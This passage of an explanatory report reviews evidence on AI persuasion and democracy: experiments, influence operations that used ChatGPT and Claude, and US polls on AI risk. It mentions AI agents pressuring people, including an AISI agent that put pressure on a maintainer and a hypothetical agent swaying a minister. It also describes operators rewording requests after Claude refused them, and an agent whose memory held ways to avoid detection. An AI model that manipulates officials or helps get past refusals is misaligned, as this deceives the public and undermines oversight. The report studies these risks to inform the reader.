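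About 14 per cent of the AI's effect therefore remained, much less than the share that survived for a month in the 2025 experiments. A voter persuaded in spring would mostly have returned to their earlier view by autumn. Fading matters less for persuasion in the last week of a campaign. It may not matter at all when an agent tries to influence an official, because an agent that needs a minister to postpone an audit only has to convince her until she signs.

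### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants had a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

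Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread, and researchers usually consider 0.2 a small effect. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two results are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 1,050 members, so an effect of 0.034 may be hard to distinguish from none.

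Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. Their study is the best evidence so far against the fear that assistants will quietly change their users' politics. However, people seldom ask about economic policy when using an assistant for everyday tasks such as planning dinner, so the chatbot may have had few chances to persuade them. The small effect could mean either that users encountered little persuasion or that they resisted it. An agent seeking influence could also bring up politics itself, though it would then risk detection.

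The result concerns one policy over two months. An assistant that gave slanted answers on many subjects for several years might have a larger combined effect, or users might notice the pattern and stop trusting the assistant.

### Does an individual connection help?

Bengio told AFP that an AI could "establish an individual connection" with a person. Such an AI might tailor its arguments to what it knows about the person, talk with them every day, or become something like a friend. Researchers have mostly tested these possibilities separately.

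Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, wrote that most scholars agreed that tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive, although some disputed it. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to a politician who used matching messages. But people may call a message persuasive because it repeats what they already think, so high ratings don't necessarily mean that the messages changed their minds.

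Experiments that measured changes of opinion found much smaller benefits from personalisation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a chatbot. The simplest gave it the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and the others also used details such as age and party. On average, personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the results of the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

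The experiments on personalisation measured how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it has more information about a person in advance, and the gain is small. They don't show that responding to the individual is useless, because even a chatbot that starts with no information can respond to the objections a person types.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied friendship with AI over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people talked with it only once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, described feelings and experiences as if they had them,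 and confided in the user. Some participants discussed personal matters and others discussed British policy.

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. On a 100-point scale, users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood. Their sadness grew over the month even as the AI became less appealing to them. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and very warm ones put some people off. An AI that remembered earlier conversations was no more appealing than one that didn't.

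These measures concern attachment, and a person can be fond of a chatbot without adopting its politics. The measure closest to influence was reliance, which covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Warmth increased reliance by less than 3 points, while talking about personal matters instead of policy increased it by almost 9. An AI may therefore gain more influence by helping people with personal problems, such as a divorce, than by being warm.

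The eight-week trial is also some evidence against a strong effect of familiarity, since people used the same chatbot throughout and their views barely changed. But people can use a chatbot regularly without caring about it. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers in their 2026 experiments, and they point out that messages can be unusually effective between people who know each other. To settle whether attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive, researchers would have to let people grow fond of a companion chatbot over several months and then have it recommend a candidate, which an ethics committee might reasonably object to.

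So far, there is good support for Bengio's claim that an AI can form a connection with a person, but not for the further claim that this connection changes political opinions.

### The supply of claims

Facts, or statements that look like facts, explain much more of the difference. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that campaigners value did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

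Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among the versions tested, and 75 per cent among models that AI companies had trained for public use.

The contest with human experts produced a similar pattern. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 at human speed. When Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders more or less disappeared. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, by nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them. But the slower AI also wrote shorter messages and gave people more time to think, so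 the number of claims may not fully explain the difference.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts directly by having an AI talk people out of conspiracy beliefs under several sets of instructions. The AI was much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. When it had no instruction to persuade and simply provided relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by about 12 points, with no detectable loss of effect.

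When the researchers asked the AI to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but still reduced belief by about 14 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every additional claim adds to the effect. Perhaps a longer list of claims mainly improves the chance of including the one fact that matters to a particular person. Someone who believes a moon landing was staged may be relying on one odd photograph, so a single good explanation could be enough, whereas a dispute over inheritance tax doesn't rest on one piece of evidence in this way.

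### What happens to accuracy

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims using an AI whose ratings they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

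False claims were probably a by-product of the pressure to keep producing evidence, not the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than before. Models may run out of good evidence and continue with false claims.

In the contest with human experts, participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether the conversation contained many false claims or few. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Competition between true and false arguments therefore protects a democracy less than one might hope, at least within a single conversation.

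Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that such uneven inaccuracies can spread "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI shifted beliefs substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction reversed the increase in conspiracy belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the conspiracy.

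Developers can therefore limit deliberate falsehoods from models they control, but someone who downloads a model can remove its restrictions. True statements can also mislead if they are chosen to help only one side.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, some of the effects in these experiments are healthy. A voter who changes her mind about a hospital plan because a chatbot showed her the real waiting times has made a better decision. But an experiment's average effect counts her the same as a voter who changed his mind because of a statistic the chatbot invented.

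### From one conversation to an electorate

A large effect on each person means little if few people have the conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore consider both whether a message reaches voters and whether they accept it. A rough calculation of the lasting effect on a whole electorate multiplies four numbers:

lasting shift = reach × take-up × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of voters who are invited to talk, and take-up is the share of invited voters who accept. Effect is the average change immediately after the conversation, and persistence is the fraction of that change that remains on voting day. The inputs in the table are illustrative, except for the persistence in the second row, which comes from the 2026 follow-up.

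| Scenario | Reach | Take-up | Effect | Persistence | Lasting shift | Equivalent in an electorate of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot | 20% | 10% | 5 points | 40% | 0.04 points | 2,000 people |
| The same chatbot, months before the vote | 20% | 10% | 5 points | 14% | 0.014 points | 700 people |
| An assistant that half the electorate already uses | 50% | Everyone reached | 1 point | Already included | 0.5 points | 25,000 people |

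The assumed take-up of 10 per cent may be too high. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026), summarising a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, just under 1 per cent, were willing to discuss politics with an AI. At that rate, the 2,000 people in the first row would fall to about 180.

The assistant has a much weaker effect on each person but sways more than twelve times as many people as the campaign's chatbot, because nobody has to be persuaded to use it. The one-point effect assumed for the assistant is an optimistic guess from the persuader's point of view. The eight-week trial found an effect of about that size, but with a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view. An assistant that did this to everyone would push supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and the effects would largely cancel out. To shift an election, it would have to favour the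 same side with all its users, and it would have no minds to change among those who already supported that side.

The last column treats each point on an opinion scale as if 1 per cent of people had changed sides. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but most of the experiments did not measure how many people changed sides. A person whose support for a tax rises from 20 to 25 still opposes it. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 may have changed sides, but may vote on other issues or not vote at all. The number of votes changed could be higher or lower than the table suggests, and for most policies it would probably be lower.

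### Differences from real politics

Nearly all of these participants were paid to take part. In the 2026 contest they earned about £12 an hour to talk with whoever the computer assigned them, and many returned for several sessions. People who would never sign up for such a study may be harder to persuade. They may also leave a conversation sooner, because an ordinary voter who finds a chatbot tiresome can close the window without losing any pay.

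No one argued against the AI persuader. In an election, a voter who has just heard 37 claims for one candidate may hear a rival's reply that evening, perhaps from an equally capable AI. If both sides had similar systems, much of the effect might cancel out. A side with a better model or more money to run it would still have an advantage, as would any company that decided which arguments its model would refuse to make.

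Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a much broader idea of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what large groups believe. Text conversations between strangers test only a small part of this. Politicians and negotiators have other skills, some of which work best in person. AI might do worse than people at these tasks or, given enough time and copies, much better. Tadepalli thinks that AI's success in the laboratory has so far not carried over to actual campaigns.

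The most important limit of these experiments, when applied to Bengio's warning, is that researchers told the AI what to argue. The experiments are good evidence that a party, company or government could use AI to shift opinion among people who agree to listen.

Models may have much less effect when nobody asks them to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, people who talked with a model explicitly told to argue for a position moved toward it, while those whose model simply gave information showed no detectable change. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite other research in which ordinary chatbot conversations did shift political views, so the evidence is mixed. Such shifts may reflect a bias from training rather than an attempt by the model to gain something.

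An experiment on self-directed persuasion would have to be quite different. Researchers could give an agent an ordinary task, such as scheduling repairs for a housing association, and arrange for one tenant's opinion to be an obstacle. They would not mention persuasion to the agent, and would record whether it tried to change the tenant's mind, how honestly it did so and whether it succeeded. AISI accidentally observed something similar when its agent put pressure on a software maintainer, but it had no comparison group.

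## What has been observed in elections and online politics

People already use AI to try to influence politics on a large scale, and many voters ask chatbots about elections. No one has documented an AI agent pursuing a political goal of its own. There is also no good evidence that AI has decided a national election, though such an effect would be hard to measure.

### The 2026 US midterms

In October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks AI-generated political advertising, said it had identified 220 such advertisements worth more than $137 million. Its figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes an AI-generated advertisement that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Many of the advertisements did not disclose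 that they used AI.

Xinhua's opening line, that AI disinformation is "flooding" voters' feeds, goes further than these numbers support. A dollar value indicates how much campaigns have adopted the technology, not how many votes they gained. AI makes attack advertisements cheaper to produce, but they are still attack advertisements, which usually change few votes.

The questions voters choose to ask AI may matter more. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which Xinhua also reports, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already seen election details in an AI search summary, but only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source of election information.

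The one-in-five figure may be somewhat high. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them, so roughly 21 per cent of adults used chatbots to look up information on any subject. Even so, far more people seem willing to ask a chatbot about an election than to debate politics with one. In the trial described earlier, fewer than 1 per cent of those invited agreed to such a debate.

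NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people asking AI to research their ballot and even choose a candidate. McQue reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and given wrong facts about voting. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and again in October. According to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who uploads a fake photograph of dumped ballots may therefore get no warning.

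A chatbot that recommends a candidate is hard to classify as operator-directed or self-directed. The voter asked for advice, and the developer probably did not choose the candidate. Nothing in these reports suggests that the chatbots made the recommendations to pursue goals of their own.

Campaigns have started trying to influence chatbots' answers. The left-wing group Run for Something launched CampSight, a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most. Its director, Eric Wilson, said, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." This is an indirect form of operator-directed persuasion, because the campaign shapes the sources and the voter may take the chatbot's answer for neutral advice. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" appears to use a cruder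 version of this tactic. Schroeder and colleagues report that it copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them.

All these findings date from before polling day, so they cannot establish whether anyone voted differently because of AI.

### Two operations that used ChatGPT

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert attempt to shift public opinion or behaviour. AI companies can sometimes watch one take shape because the people running it use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

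The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. In one scheme, they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

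A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Because of that response, OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had come across.

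Researchers often use the Breakout Scale to rate how far such operations spread, though it doesn't measure how many people they persuade. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first time it had given that rating.

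AI also did little of the work. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Sending a false email to a school, however, could have been done twenty years ago without AI.

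AI contributed more to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though the number who read the articles is unknown. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which an Iranian operation "would have struggled a lot more with" a few years ago.

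Both operations were operator-directed, and nobody measured whether they changed opinions.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described nine more operations, one of them a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data, looking for divisions over race, religion and royalty. They also built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts on X that each imitated an ordinary user for a while before joining a campaign. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician received, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account.

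The platform's dashboards showed millions of views for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures and found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities. Fake accounts can produce a large total by viewing each other's posts, and a company that sells influence has good reason to exaggerate its success to its customers.

The table summarises the other eight operations.

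| Audience | Operator | Claude's main work | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A media coordinator linked to Russia's former Wagner network | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
| Six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | People supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |
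| Iran and other countries | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | Three |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person supporting the Awami League | Fabricated news | Three |
| Iranians at home and abroad | A network linked to the MEK, an exiled opposition group | Impersonation, personal profiles and posts | Two |
| Kenya | One local operator | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
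| Social media users, the UN and European politicians | A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony and dossiers | Three |

Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, partly because Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience. The material reached the most people where state media distributed it. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-backed radio station broadcast it every day. Unusually, the Emirati operation tried to influence institutions as well as the public. It produced testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic gives inconsistent accounts of whether anyone delivered it.

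OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used invented American and Chinese immigrant identities in US debates about AI and data centres. OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes a sham institute that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The institute's posts received few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

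### Has anyone used an AI swarm?

None of these operations is known to have used what Schroeder and colleagues call a malicious AI swarm, in which agents coordinate and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight, though several had some of these features.

The Bangladeshi operation needed very little oversight. Its operator wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for images. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them for YouTube weeks in advance, so they could not reflect viewers' reactions.

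The operators linked to the MEK shared an AI agent whose long-term memory held lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise AI was involved. The impersonation is the closest documented case to the "individual connection" Bengio described to AFP, though it exploited trust the activist had earned. A committee and several layers of managers still approved the operation's work.

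The French agency's network was as large as a swarm but crudely coordinated. Its sites were detectable because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. There may also be a case in China. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents appear to show the company GoLaxy using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These internal documents are better evidence of the company's plans than of what its system did in public.

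The clearest example of many agents organising themselves is still the attack on Hugging Face, which had no political purpose.

### Whose goals did the AI serve?

Human operators chose the side, the audience and the message in every operation described above. Claude sometimes departed from its instructions, but it did so by refusing. In the Central African Republic, it refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. It also resisted some requests for a fabricated dossier in the Malaysian operation. In both cases, the operators reworded their requests and carried on.

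However, threat reports are a poor place to look for AI agents that persuade people on their own initiative, because the teams that write them search for customers who break the rules. If a city's traffic agent began slanting its reports to win over council members, it would be working from a legitimate account for a customer who had done nothing wrong. Finding such a case would require examining what agents do and say during ordinary work. The lack of any political example is therefore weaker evidence against Bengio's warning than it first appears.

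### The sceptical case

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. They find that the large effects many had predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They argue that demand, distribution and trust all limit persuasion.

Voters already had more political material than they could read, and AI does not give them more time to read it. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most that Anthropic identified drew little response. Distribution is also limited, because a story needs a radio station, a newspaper or a popular account to carry it. People tend to discount unfamiliar sources, which is presumably why the Iranian operators worked so hard to get into real publications.

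Others reached similar conclusions about 2024. That January, a robocall with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* reports Bruce Schneier's view that such incidents were significant but do not seem to have been decisive. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had mainly increased the speed and scale of influence operations, although researchers had also expected it to make them more sophisticated. They described the material as "AI slop".

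During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes some of the limits on what human staff could do.

The sceptical argument is strong against the fear that floods of fake posts will decide elections, but weaker against concerns about AI assistants. A voter who asks a chatbot about a race already wants the information, and the company that runs the chatbot already has a way to reach voters. Low trust may still limit the effect, but people often act on sources they would not call their most credible.

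### What might have gone unseen

Some critics thought the reassurance came too soon. Just Security's *Don’t Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, published in mid-2024, warned against a "false sense of security". Simon and Altay studied elections held before agents could work for days with little help, and the "yet" in their title allows that the technology could change the answer. The Iranian articles suggest that quality has since begun to improve. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

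Covert influence is also hard to detect, and in the United States detection may be getting worse. Sources quoted in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the midterms. Few reports of interference could therefore mean either that little occurred or that fewer people were looking for it.

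This reply has limits, because if a lack of visible effects counted as a sign of hidden influence, no evidence could count against the claim that such influence exists. An operation large enough to swing a national election has to reach many people, some of whom would probably notice, while an agent that misled one minister might leave almost no trace. The lack of visible effects is therefore more reassuring about mass persuasion than about influence over officials.

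### Biased samples and missing comparisons

Detected operations are not a representative sample. OpenAI and Anthropic see only what people do with their own models, and no AI company monitors someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. The operators they catch may also be the careless ones. The Russians described their work to ChatGPT, which Linvill thinks helped to expose them, and the Iranians using Claude repeatedly named their own institutions. More careful operators may be more successful. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the typical operation may be even less impressive.

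The effect of fabricated claims on an election can't be observed directly, because the same election can't be rerun without them. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Her party kept its majority. The claims may have had no effect, or the party might have won by more without them.

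Opinion polls cannot easily measure an operation's effect on voters. If an operation lowered a party's support by half a percentage point in a close race, pollsters would need to question about 157,000 people beforehand and as many again afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. A typical poll questions about 1,000. Even if pollsters found a change, a scandal or a rise in fuel prices during the same weeks might have caused it.

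A social media platform could do better, since it knows which users saw the fake posts. But people who saw many of them may already have differed politically from other users. To make a fair comparison, the platform could hide a newly discovered network from a random half of its users and survey both halves, but it would have to deliberately leave the other half exposed to the deception.

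## What surveys and framing experiments show

Bengio has argued that governments would act on AI once people understood the danger. Most Americans already tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but few treat it as a priority when they vote. More of them fear what people will do with AI than what agents will do on their own. All the polls described here are American, so they are a poor guide to opinion in Canada or Europe.

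### Extinction in the polls

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Public First had polled 2,064 adults for Politico about the risk of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said it was almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate. Public First finished polling on 15 September, the day Bengio spoke to AFP, so his interview cannot have influenced the answers.

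Other questions produced much lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in late May and early June, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table adds two YouGov polls, one for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and one from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

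| Subject of the question | Date | Answers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | Moderate or higher | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| The same question | September 2026 | Significant or almost certain | 37% | The Express Tribune |
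| AI will destroy humanity | October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| A technology will end the human race | Early 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% | YouGov |
| Humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | Likely | 27% | Jain |

Events may explain some of these differences, since the Hugging Face breach and the resignations from AI companies came between the June and September polls. The pollsters also sampled different groups. But wording almost certainly matters too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are very concerned, because everyone's life is at stake, but they would not call extinction likely. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct", and a respondent might agree with it because they think AI will ruin art and friendship.

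A condition in the question can also change its meaning. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect proper safeguards can agree and still be optimistic.

Some people may agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the Yahoo poll, 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, but 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). At least 24 per cent must have agreed with both. Both could be true, since people can lose control of things that have no intelligence, such as forest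 fires, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of respondents had reasoned this out.

The answer options also affect the results of polls on policy. Public First offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, and 48 per cent chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A politician could cite the first poll as support for a halt and the second as support for moderation, though the public may have held the same views in both.

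### A widening political gap

Repeating a question is a better way to detect change. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. Concern was similar among liberals (42 per cent) and conservatives (45 per cent). By September 2026 it had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and was 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

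As the new warnings appeared, worry about AI rose on one side of American politics and barely changed on the other. Trump's dismissal of the warnings as hoaxes may be part of the reason, though the gap could have opened before then. The divide is not yet complete, since 60 per cent of 2024 Trump voters and 70 per cent of Harris voters in the Public First poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

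### Elections and public information

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 51 per cent expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years, and 12 per cent expected it to help. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that only 22 per cent thought AI would make it easier to know what information about the government is true. However, 46 per cent thought it would make complicated information easier to understand, which is also useful to voters.

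In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 citizens, 73 per cent opposed AI recommending how people should vote and 8 per cent supported it. Respondents were more open to investment advice from AI, which 39 per cent accepted and 34 per cent rejected. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of 1,000 people wanted campaigns always to disclose when they use AI to write or generate messages.

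It is harder to tell how AI ranks among threats to elections. In a poll reported in PBS's *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*, a third of respondents chose voter fraud as the biggest threat to safe and accurate elections, 26 per cent chose misleading information, 24 per cent voter suppression and 8 per cent foreign interference. AI could contribute to several of these. A Russian operation that uses a chatbot to write false stories, for example, involves both foreign interference and misleading information.

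Quinnipiac came closest to distinguishing operator-directed from self-directed persuasion, although it asked about harm to humanity in general. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. Most respondents thus ranked the two concerns in the same order as Bengio did to RAI in June. But they had to choose one, and many may worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

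### Worry without priority

In the June poll by The Argument, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause extinction did not name it, and these voters made up a quarter of all voters.

Verasight found that most people doubt they have any influence over how AI is governed. This weakens Bengio's comparison with COVID-19, in which public understanding led quickly to government action. During the pandemic, people could see hospitals filling up and knew what they were supposed to do. By contrast, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

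Polls show broad support for regulating AI, even though people give the issue low priority. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reports, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A government would probably meet little public resistance if it adopted Bengio's licensing proposal, though it might not lose many votes by ignoring him.

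People seem to react more strongly when AI affects them locally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people in late winter and again four months later, in summer. The share opposed to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

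### Expert surveys and personal estimates

Wording also affects experts' answers. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so consistent answers to the second question would have been no higher than answers to the first.

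The researchers answered that survey three years ago, long before agents broke into any of the companies described earlier. On questions related to democracy, more than half thought that the spread of false information and authoritarian control of populations each deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers show how worried the researchers were, but they don't give a probability that a democracy would fail.

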